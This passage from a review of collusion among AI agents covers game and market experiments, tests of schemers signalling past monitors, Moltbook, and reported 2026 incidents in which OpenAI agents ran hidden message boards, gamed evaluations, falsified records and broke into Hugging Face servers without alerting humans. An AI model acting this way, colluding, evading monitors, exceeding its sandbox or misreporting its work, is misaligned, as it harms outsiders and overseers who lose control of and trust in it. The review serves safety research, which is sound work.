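In Liar's Bar, the allies challenged each other much less often after the channel opened. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6% of the claims they could have challenged to 30.7%. Their bluffing rate rose only slightly, from 43.9% to 51.4%, but a bluff was now much safer when the partner played next. Their scores tripled. In the control runs, the same two players' challenge rate stayed at about 96% throughout.

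The other players may not have lost anything in that game. Zeng and Rudzicz argue that they did, because these players averaged 3.06 points after the channel opened, compared with 3.89 in the runs without a tool. But they were already averaging 2.99 before the channel opened, so the channel seems to have had little effect on their scores. The allies could still pull far ahead of them, as they did, because Liar's Bar awards points for particular events, such as emptying one's hand unchallenged, instead of dividing a fixed total.

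Cleanup produced the opposite pattern. The allies gained nothing measurable from the channel, but they still colluded in the sense that matters most to outsiders, because the other two players' scores fell almost to zero. Those players also nearly stopped cleaning the river and zapping, presumably because they spent most of the game frozen. The allies zapped no more often than before, which suggests that they stopped zapping each other and aimed at the other two.

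The exact figures are not very reliable, because each condition had only three runs. Zeng and Rudzicz describe their significance tests as exploratory, since games in the same run share a history and are not independent. But the challenge rate and the Cleanup outsiders' scores changed so much, and the control runs varied so little, that chance is an unlikely explanation for either change.

### What the agents wrote to each other

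Zeng and Rudzicz also analysed 1,869 messages from 31 games of Liar's Bar, about 60 per game. They sorted the messages into categories by searching for typical phrases, and one message could fall into several categories.

| Content of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Suggestions about strategy | 93.3% |
| Affirmations of the alliance | 90.2% |
| Disclosure of the sender's cards | 79.6% |
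| Promises not to challenge the partner | 73.7% |
| Naming an opponent to eliminate | 73.6% |
| References to secrecy | 45.3% |
| Plans to bluff | 12.3% |

The promises not to challenge are the most informative category, because they match what the allies did. Zeng and Rudzicz report that no prompt for the channel asked for such promises, so the agents came up with them on their own. References to secrecy are less informative, because the offer had described the channel as secret and the agents may only be repeating the word.

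A phrase search also can't show whether a message is true or makes sense. One agent told its ally that it held three aces, a queen and a joker, a hand that the game's dealing rule does not allow. The agent named Luke at one point agreed to a plan to eliminate Lily and Luke. Even so, these small and sometimes confused models kept the one agreement that mattered, which was not to challenge each other. That promise is easy to remember, and each ally could see whether the other kept it.

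### High prices without a channel

Language models can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in which language models competed on price in a simulated market. The models sustained prices 30 to 40% above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt altered their strategies.

In the auction's silent condition, the sellers' reasoning contained some signs of coordination, but their high asking prices did not last. The two markets used different models, but they also had different buyers. Buyers in the auction made their own bids and could hold out, whereas Fish and colleagues had no language models acting as buyers. A regulator who removed the communication channel would therefore see different effects in different markets, and might see none where sellers can already follow each other's prices and customers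 cannot bargain.

### How much comes from the instruction?

Agents usually get their goals from a prompt, which can push them towards collusion whether or not they can talk to each other. In one version of the auction, Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the company's chief executive. The executive told each seller that management was tracking the average price of its completed trades, and that the company would "decommission" a seller that did not maintain healthy profit margins.

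The chief executive's message raised the average trade price from 90.52 to 96.26 dollars, with an interval of 95.84 to 96.60. This increase was about twice as large as the channel's effect and far less uncertain. Coordination scores were high from the first round. A warning that a regulator was reading the sellers' messages lowered prices in the ordinary auction, but hardly lowered them after the chief executive's message.

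The whole increase can't be attributed to collusion, though, because the chief executive's message rewarded a high price per trade, so a seller with no interest in its rivals would also have held out for more. Agrawal and colleagues raise this possibility. Every seller in this part of the experiment had a channel, so the results don't show what effect the message would have had without one.

Nakamura and colleagues found a similar contrast in their teams. When they told the two agents with the private channel to maximise their own combined reward, the pair's advantage rose in fifteen of the nineteen models, compared with eleven when the pair had the channel but not the instruction. A count of fifteen or more would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. Here too, the main comparison lacks a group that received the instruction without the private channel, so it can't show whether the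 pair needed the channel to carry out the instruction.

Even with both, some pairs achieved little. In the hospital task, the researchers told pairs to lower the whole team's reward. Pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources raised the team's regret (on a scale from 0 to 1) to between 0.16 and 0.30, compared with less than 0.10 for well-behaved teams. Pairs of ordinary departments reached 0.20 at most, and only 0.07 with one model, because they controlled too little to do much harm. In the software task, colluders who claimed authority, or who asked for favours in return for help, sometimes all chose the same attractive job and did worse than if they had not tried to persuade anyone.

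The secret hint in Zeng and Rudzicz's games comes closest to an instruction without a channel. In Liar's Bar, the hint to the allies was to challenge the other players and not each other. The allies' average score rose by about 10 points with the hint and by about 21 with the channel, perhaps because the channel also let them share their cards. In Cleanup, the hint alone reduced the outsiders' scores to almost nothing, just as the channel did, so two agents with the same secret instructions did not need to talk to keep the others from scoring.

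The standard offer of the channel also included language about fighting against and eliminating the other players, so the agents who accepted it already had a purpose for the channel. The games don't show how they would have used one that came with no explanation.

Instructions also affected whether models accepted the tools. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's to 24%. Acceptance of the channel remained higher, at 100% for GPT-4.1 and 68% for DeepSeek-R1. The eight open models accepted or refused exactly as before.

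### Did the channel cause the collusion or only reveal it?

When agents can talk, collusion may appear to increase partly because their messages make it easier to detect. Agrawal and colleagues guarded against this by removing the sellers' messages before scoring their reasoning. This helps only in part, because a seller who has just read a rival's proposal has more reason to mention it when planning the next price. Some of the higher coordination score may come from such mentions, which is another reason to give the trade prices more weight, even though they are uncertain.

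Liar's Bar is the clearest case of a channel changing what agents did. The challenge rate is calculated from the players' moves, so a researcher could have measured its fall without reading the messages, which help explain it. The evidence is weaker because the setting is far from a real market. Four small models played a card game and were given an offer that came close to an instruction for using the channel.

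To compare the agents' words with their actions, Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the messages for signs of collusion from 0 to 5. When agents had the private channel but no instruction to favour themselves, the score rose by a point or more in only two of the nineteen models, although the pair's advantage rose in eleven. With the instruction, the score rose by that much in fifteen models. Models with higher-scoring messages did not gain a larger advantage. If anything, they gained a slightly smaller one, with correlations of −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it.

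Some of that mismatch comes from what Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper", where agents plan in their messages to collude but often don't act on the plan. Counting suspicious messages would therefore overestimate the harm those agents did. In other teams, the pair gained an advantage while its messages looked harmless, either because the agents had done nothing wrong or because the model reading the messages had missed the collusion.

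## Can channels help agents find allies and gather influence?

In the experiments so far, researchers put a few possible colluders together as sellers in one market or players in one game. Another worry is that channels might let a group of agents keep growing, or let one agent gain many followers.

### How a group could grow

Suppose a company runs several hundred coding agents, and one of them works out that it can finish sooner by switching off the tests that check its code. For this to become a group habit, the agent has to find others in the same position. It has to recruit at least one of them, perhaps the agent that reviews its code and could report it. Other agents have to defer to it, taking its word that the shortcut is fine instead of asking the people they work for. The behaviour then has to spread to agents that never dealt with the first one. The group also needs a memory that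 outlasts its members, because an agent usually stops when its task ends.

A directory makes it easier for agents to find each other. A broadcast function helps them recruit others and spread a behaviour, since one message reaches everybody. A shared store also helps a behaviour spread, and it serves as memory because later agents can read what earlier ones wrote. None of these creates deference, which depends more on how developers trained the agents and what their principals told them.

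A formula from the study of epidemics shows why reach matters. If each convert's suggestion is read by c agents, and a share p of them adopt it and pass it on, each convert produces R = c × p new converts. When agents message 5 others each and one reader in ten adopts the idea, R is 0.5, and a single starter leads to an average group of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, including itself. If they broadcast to 30 with the same adoption rate, R is 3, and the group gains 3 members, then 9, then 27, until it runs short of new readers. A note in a shared store also raises c, because agents can read it after its author has stopped. Real readers differ, however, and one that alerts a human could end the process.

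### Recognising a partner in public

A directory can list an agent's address and skills, but not whether it would go along with a forbidden plan. An agent that asks openly risks being reported. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could still find willing partners in a public discussion that a monitor was reading.

The researchers simulated an office chat at a fictitious company, where three, five or seven instances of the same model discussed a payment system. Two were "schemers" with secret instructions to identify any fellow schemers, without knowing whether there were any or how many. The other agents had instructions to do their work and flag suspicious behaviour. Each schemer could privately name one partner, once, or declare that it had none. A trial succeeded if the two schemers named each other within 15 rounds. In one version the schemers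 got no advice on how to signal, and in the other the researchers advised them to use deniable cues that fitted the work discussion.

| Trials in which the schemers found each other (%) | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no advice | 70.0 | 43.3 | 36.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with advice | 93.3 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no advice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with advice | 90.0 | 83.3 | 60.0 |
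| GPT-5.1, no advice | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.1, with advice | 43.3 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Both schemers guess at random | 25.0 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

Each figure comes from 30 trials, so the smaller differences mean little. Without advice, only Gemini did better than guessing. Claude's private notes show that it often held back to avoid detection, and GPT-5.1 mostly waited for the other schemer to reveal itself. Claude's results with advice suggest that it already had the ability but did not choose to use it. No ordinary colleague flagged a schemer in any trial.

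The monitors were also language models, and Kaushik and colleagues set each one's threshold to flag 5% of the innocent agents. The monitors caught at least one schemer in 17% to 45% of the Gemini pairs that had succeeded without advice. A Gemini monitor that read the complete transcript afterwards caught only 22% of these pairs, compared with 82% of the Gemini pairs that had received advice. When the researchers described the schemers' methods to the monitors beforehand, the monitors still caught only 27% to 54% of the unadvised pairs.

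A second experiment suggests one reason monitors let such exchanges pass. The schemer already knew its accomplice, and the two could gain by jointly taking points from a third player. A "cop" read the schemer's message and could fine it. When the message was vague, accomplices joined in almost as often as when it was direct, but the fines were smaller. The cops' written reasoning still identified the vague message as attempted collusion in 81% to 99% of cases, and those that held back cited its deniability. However, the researchers had supplied these messages, and the models were worse at writing their own. Under monitoring, Claude managed an indirect proposal in nine of 50 attempts and Gemini in none. Both improved when they could see the results of earlier rounds.

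These results concern the schemers' ability more than their inclination, since the researchers gave them their goal. Each trial also ended once the partners had identified each other, before they did anything together. Both partners were copies of the same model, so they may have recognised each other's cues more easily than agents from different developers would.

### Why would other agents follow?

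An agent can gain influence over a group if the others defer to it, and their training may be one reason they do. William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reports this explanation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), which he wrote after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI believes its training played an important role, because it had trained agents to work as subagents that take tasks from an "orchestrator" agent. An agent with that habit may also take tasks from a peer that has no authority to assign them.

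Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found other signs of deference in experiments for its paper *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of episodes. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Agents in groups like these may give more weight to an early appearance of agreement than to the evidence.

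In another test, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models were generally harder to fool, which would make p smaller in the formula above.

However, agents do not always treat each other as allies. Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without mentioning the others. Each assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they sabotaged each other. Mythos 5 reached a truce most often, in 98% of 120 runs. In several of these, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers handed over the program and gave up their own users' instructions. One agent had looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour its own language.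 The truce ended a destructive fight, but two of the three users didn't get what they asked for, under an arrangement they had no part in.

Similar behaviour can also look like influence when there is none. In one run, 18 of 30 copies of one model that started at the same time chose the same name for their branch of the code, though nobody had led them to it. That similarity may help a group form quickly. In a pricing game with three to eight sellers, agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. But similar agents can abandon cooperation together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, agents that could talk still all defected at the same time.

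### Do groups move towards bigger goals?

Anderson argues that "rogue swarms", groups of agents that have escaped their overseers' control, will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that formed them. He attributes this tendency to formation, drift and selection, and takes the core of the argument from a post by Hu and Mallen.

One argument is that an agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and wider access than an agent with a modest one, so it is less likely to succeed alone and more likely to seek help. Anderson notes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident mainly looked for others after getting stuck. This supports the link between getting stuck and seeking help, but their task was only a cybersecurity evaluation, not an ambitious goal. He expects that as agents improve, they will get stuck on modest goals less often, so those that do get stuck will increasingly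 be the ones with ambitious goals. He may be right, but people also give more capable agents harder work, and an agent can get stuck on a hard task without being ambitious.

Anderson uses "drift" to mean changes of goal within a group. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, those with ambitious goals have more reason to recruit others, so ambitious goals should spread further. He calls this more speculative, and the one well-known case counts against it. The Hugging Face swarm kept to a modest goal, which he describes as getting the answers to its evaluation. He also says it is unclear whether agents with ambitious goals win more converts per attempt. In the formula, ambition might raise c, the number of agents approached, but lower p if bold proposals alarm more of them.

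If overseers or accidents eliminate some groups, selection will leave the ones that are hardest to get rid of. OpenAI once cleared the swarm's message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again, which is some evidence that groups can persist. Anderson then infers that more persistent groups will be more ambitious, but the incident provides no evidence for this, because the swarm persisted with the same modest goal. He accepts that the incident gives mixed support and expects all three tendencies to strengthen as agents become more capable.

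A group doesn't need grand goals to harm people, though. Chan and colleagues suggest that better cooperation between agents could hurt outsiders, including people less able to use the technology. Suppose the agents of thirty restaurants combine their orders and buy a port's entire catch every morning. All thirty owners are happy, but a small restaurant without an agent has no fish to sell.

Such coalitions would be easier to start with an assurance contract, in which each party commits only if enough others do, as on the fundraising site Kickstarter. No restaurant's agent would have to risk going first. Chan and colleagues suggest these contracts as a way for agents to fund useful projects.

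### How much does a group gain at present?

If a group of agents can do little more than its members could do separately, there is less reason to worry about agents finding allies. Anthropic compared agents working together with agents working separately to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. In one condition, a swarm of 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and searched wherever they liked. In the other, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

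With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But the independent agents had to search the core code, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in flaws found per token. That may be slightly unfair to the swarm, which found about 4.9 core-code flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents, even though its total includes tokens it spent elsewhere. The swarm could choose where to look as well as talk, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the forum contributed.

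Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated swarms will eventually do better than independent searches. Anderson thinks coordination already matters more in real attacks, where many agents can act before defenders respond and one agent's discovery can help another use what it has found.

Large groups of agents did badly when their work depended on each other's. Anthropic asked swarms of up to 80 agents to build a computer game in 12 hours, and every version was poor. Making one agent chief executive and having it assign work to the others made little difference. Older models left many of their proposed changes unmerged, and the problem got worse as the swarm grew. Most newer models avoided conflicts by hardly touching each other's files. Agents like these would probably struggle to run a complicated conspiracy, although copying a simple shortcut requires much less coordination.

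The spread of bad behaviour also seems fairly easy to limit for now. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied how misaligned ideas (ideas that conflict with what developers intended) pass between agents and found the risks currently easy to mitigate. He adds that this result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate ideas that would catch on. Anderson thinks spread through subliminal associations, which Weckbecker and colleagues studied, would be much harder to filter. Even in the Hugging Face case, he suspects most agents that found the message board were already looking for ways to cheat, so the board may have encouraged them more than it converted them.

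### Moltbook

Moltbook, the largest public test of these ideas, opened on 28 January 2026. It is a forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Its public feed works as a broadcast, and its old posts serve as a shared store.

Within days, agents were discussing how to leave it. The Blaze's *AI chatbots are creating private spaces where 'our humans' can't see* describes a post proposing encrypted messages that neither the server nor any human could read. "The town square needs a back room," the agent wrote. Another agent wanted a way to coordinate that people couldn't follow. Others objected, and one asked, "Do we need to hide?" An account called AgentComms announced a relay service where agents could register, find each other and send direct messages. A human YouTuber managed to join it. The Blaze could not establish whether any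 agents were really communicating in secret.

Some of the most alarming material on Moltbook was fake. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, human users staged the viral post in which an agent urged others to develop a secret language. An unsecured database let people post as any agent. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents at the time, but security researchers at Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them.

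In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how much people were steering Moltbook's agents. The agents typically check the site on a fixed schedule, so Li treated regular gaps between posts as a sign of autonomy and irregular gaps as a sign of human prompting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and the rest fell in between. None of six viral themes began with a clearly regular account. Talk of secret languages had the least clear origin, which Li rated "mixed".

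The percentages are only a rough guide, because an agent that checks the site on schedule but posts only when it has something to say would also look irregular. Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed new credentials. Irregular accounts dominated the first six hours after the restart, which Li attributes to people logging their agents back in. But Li also attributes a high share of regular accounts over the next few days to those agents needing no manual help, and the two explanations cannot both be right. *Let There Be Claws*, another early analysis, takes the more cautious view that public traces alone are not enough to distinguish human prompting from agents' own choices.

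Moltbook's agents showed little sign of forming lasting alliances. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts happened when an agent commented on a new post with few upvotes, and only 0.8% when an agent mentioned another by name. Agents returned each other's comments about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. About 91% of the posts and comments on the viral themes were top-level posts rather than replies. Li interprets this as broadcasting, but the same pattern would appear if agents read a post and then wrote their own version.

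A few accounts became highly visible, but probably because of human involvement. Four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments, nearly all on 5 February, and often posted within seconds of each other. Li concludes that someone was running them as a bot farm. Attention was also very uneven, with the top 10% of posts receiving 96.64% of upvotes, according to a finding cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026).

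Moltbook could also influence agents that never visit it, if developers train new models on its posts. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Moltbook Files* by training an existing model on about 232,000 posts. In the strongest version of the training, the model's score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on the same amount of Reddit text, written mainly by people, lowered the score to 21.4%, so most of the drop did not depend on agents having written the text. Brach and colleagues call Moltbook "more of a harmless slopocalypse", but warn of remaining risks such as traits passing to future models.

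Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who praised the founders' "approach to connecting agents through an always-on directory". That directory makes it easier for agents to find each other. Financial Express' *How Meta’s new terms of service for Moltbook* reports that new terms of service soon made people solely responsible for what their agents do.

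By October the site had become more technical. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) counted 2.92 million registered agents, only 7.3% of which the site had verified and linked to a human. In samples of posts, references to the crustacean-themed religion that had helped make Moltbook famous fell from 16.7% in the viral phase to 0.7% between June and September, while posts about security and permissions rose from 6.8% to 13.8%. The ten most active accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts, up from 6%. But Exame found no proof that the agents themselves decided what to publish, and post counts can't show whether other agents followed the most active accounts.

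## What did agents do when they had no approved channel?

People had built a forum for Moltbook's agents. In three other cases that came to light in 2026, agents communicated even though their developers or testers meant them to work separately.

The most serious case involved OpenAI's agents and ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them in for six days, during which they had about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board.

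Their account is the more independent of the two, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from it. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in, to read it. They warn that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about.

### The board that OpenAI cleared

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, virtual computers with restricted access to anything outside them. It usually intends the agents to have no contact with each other, and for some tasks it also blocks internet access. But many agents installed software from the same internal server.

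On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have a copy, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and write their own. OpenAI had given all of them the same login for the server, so they could start a message board without breaking into anything. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet.

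An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity evaluation that were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted that decision when the technical report appeared.

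On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it failed. Staff investigated, found that agents had obtained administrator rights, and rebuilt the server, which erased the messages as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the outage were not aware of the board or the significance of the agents' communication. The company writes in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but its summary from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have".

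Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the following afternoon, agents had set up a new board, and a few hours later another agent, unaware of that board, started a second one that became much more popular.

### Why agents went looking for help

The evaluation was ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, which makes those tasks unintentionally impossible.

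The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agent that founded the main board had concluded that its own task was impossible, and it asked for ideas in its first message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority joined. Most of those that joined had been looking for a way to cheat on a hopeless task when they found the board. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to take part, possibly because they had more time to get stuck and explore.

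### What the agents shared

Wijk and colleagues sorted the messages by searching for typical patterns. The agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 messages, asked questions or made requests in 19,000, and reported results in nearly 7,000. They also exchanged at least 5,000 files, including programs that other agents could run.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained the flag improperly. They spent days trying to fool this check, which didn't exist in OpenAI's version, and OpenAI says this did not raise their scores. A shared board can spread mistakes, and no agent seems to have corrected this one.

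About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent arrived with the same impossible task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent began to organise the others, though no human had put it in charge. When it was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

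Some of this work required agents to risk their own tasks. The coordinator had certain agents persuade others that were low on budget to try experiments that might end their runs. One volunteer announced its test and never reported back, and within ten minutes others were warning against repeating it. Another agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget, but agreed after others urged it on. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

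The repeated-game model of collusion does not predict this, because sellers in that model cooperate only for their own later profits, and an agent at the end of its run has none. However, many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they may have thought they were giving up very little.

The agents also developed rules. An agent could ask the others to hold off while it worked, or invite them to veto a plan. These rules didn't always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and then went ahead, and others complained that their requests to hold off had been ignored. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents began signing their messages so that others could check who wrote them, though one of the 19 acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

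### How 700 agents joined a break-in

The agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records that showed how the scoring system worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and a second agent reproduced the result and shared it.

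The share of active agents working on the break-in then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Around 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained more credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour and list each one's apparent reasons.

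| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scoring system, or information about it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

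The researchers did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, nearly all the agents expected to learn something useful for their own tasks, and relatively few joined mainly out of loyalty or obedience. Participation also rose suddenly after a practical success, not an appeal for help. This suggests the board mattered most for spreading discoveries among agents that already wanted the same thing.

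Still, the agents did take other agents' behaviour into account. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another had decided against running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When a third agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the second agent treated the message as permission and carried on.

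These quotations show that peers sometimes supplied an excuse or an order, but not how often an agent would have stopped without one. A stuck agent with internet access and a leaked password might have tried the same thing alone, but it would have been much less likely to get as far, because different agents found the credentials, confirmed the first disclosure of data and broke further into the servers. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, though they had no comparison group of isolated agents.

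### Did any of them object?

A few agents refused to take part. One agent in the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out entirely. OpenAI quotes others that "walked away" from the board, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Some agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

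Agents also set limits on particular tactics. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using an email account it had reached through a compromised system. It worried that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), so it asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent vetoed it, and the first agent dropped the idea. Both still went on working with a group that was breaking into a company's servers.

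No agent reported concerns to a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that had considered doing so and found between three and six. Some decided that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to do it and did not look for one. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." A few brought their concerns to the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

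### Who was watching?

OpenAI used AI monitors to read agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in. Anderson writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring. OpenAI's account is narrower. It says it deliberately left out the safeguards that block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability, and that it had not extended all its other protections to internal evaluations.

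Ordinary security alarms remained active. One led staff to the message board on 27 June, and another revealed the administrator-level intrusion on 5 July, but the people who responded either did not learn of the board or did not think it serious enough to stop the evaluation. A third went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in, and this time the investigation led OpenAI to its own agents within a day.

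The agents made no elaborate effort to hide their conversation. Most of the messages were clipped but readable, and the server preserved them well enough for Wijk and colleagues to reconstruct much of the episode. The agents tried to deceive the automated scoring system and get past automated security checks, but they seldom considered how to avoid human readers. At least 96 of the transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. All the falsifications the researchers found were small tests, though subtler ones would have been harder to notice.

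OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents' reasoning was so explicit. But OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident, so this doesn't show how well the monitors would detect something unfamiliar.

The board outlasted most of the agents that built it. Many stopped abruptly early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down. A later group found the board again after 13 July. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access.

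### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, four researchers made a second case public. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on the public internet, mostly on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that people had almost stopped using. The agents gave themselves more than 3,700 names, many of which included "OpenAI".

The agents had to look up facts under time limits, usually in five rounds. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question, then a long break, then only 65 seconds for the next. Many agents received questions that others had already answered. An agent that could learn a later question in advance or copy an answer therefore had a large advantage.

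The agents could read the web but were not supposed to write to it. On 24 May, they made their first successful edit to the wiki, and for about three weeks they mostly posted useful links. Activity jumped on 16 June, when they began addressing each other directly, and over the next seven days they made around 13,000 edits. They asked for answers, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. One agent posted such a method on 20 June, and 14 minutes later another claimed it had worked.

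Meanwhile, a wiki administrator was deleting their pages. One agent noticed that the deletions went in alphabetical order and made a backup page with a name near the end of the alphabet.

The researchers call this collusion because working together gave the agents an advantage their developers had not intended. It also meets the definition used here, since it defeated the rule against writing to the web and, presumably, the purpose of the time limits. It slightly harmed outsiders by filling a volunteer site with thousands of pages that someone had to remove.

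collusion.wiki had no access to the agents' chains of thought, and the researchers could not tell whether the task was for training or for testing. That the agents belonged to OpenAI is their inference. Besides the names, they point out that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and that requests from ChatGPT's page-fetching tool usually followed within minutes. An outside customer could have run OpenAI models in the same cloud, but the researchers think that would have been too expensive, and that OpenAI's public safeguards would probably have blocked some of what the agents attempted. The combined evidence is strong, though circumstantial.

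The researchers reconstruct OpenAI's response from visits to the wiki. Addresses they attribute to OpenAI employees first appeared on 21 June, and 33 of these addresses visited on 26 June. The agents stopped editing on 22 June, after editing on 26 of the previous 30 days, and returned only briefly in early July. The researchers conclude that OpenAI had discovered the board and probably intervened, though the timing would also fit a run that ended on its own. The first edition of their page included the summary "OpenAI noticed and said nothing", which refers to the period before they published.

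They also note that neither report of 26 August explicitly mentions the wiki. The omission is unsurprising in the METR and Redwood report, which covered only the events around Hugging Face. OpenAI's broader report gives a "hypothetical example" of agents using a shared web page to trade answers to numbered test questions. The example closely resembles what happened on the wiki but does not name a site.

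The researchers believe the wiki's agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, agents at the same company started two separate boards within weeks of each other. The first known attempt to edit a public wiki came on 11 May, one day before the first note on OpenAI's internal server.

### Coordination between test runs

The third case involved a model from a different developer, Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on cybersecurity tests of the model. According to Anderson's summary of the findings, an agent pressured a volunteer who maintained open-source software to accept malicious code. Separate instances of the model also used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created.

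Anderson judges this coordination less serious than OpenAI's case, and nothing in his summary suggests a group of similar size. It matters because the model came from another company, so a fault specific to OpenAI's server or training cannot explain all three cases. Anderson suspects that these agents, like the Hugging Face agents, were misbehaving before they met others.

### Did their training teach them to do this?

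OpenAI links its agents' deference to subagent training, which may also explain why the agents looked for one another. In this training, a model can start several subagents, give each a part of the task and exchange information with them through an official collaboration tool.

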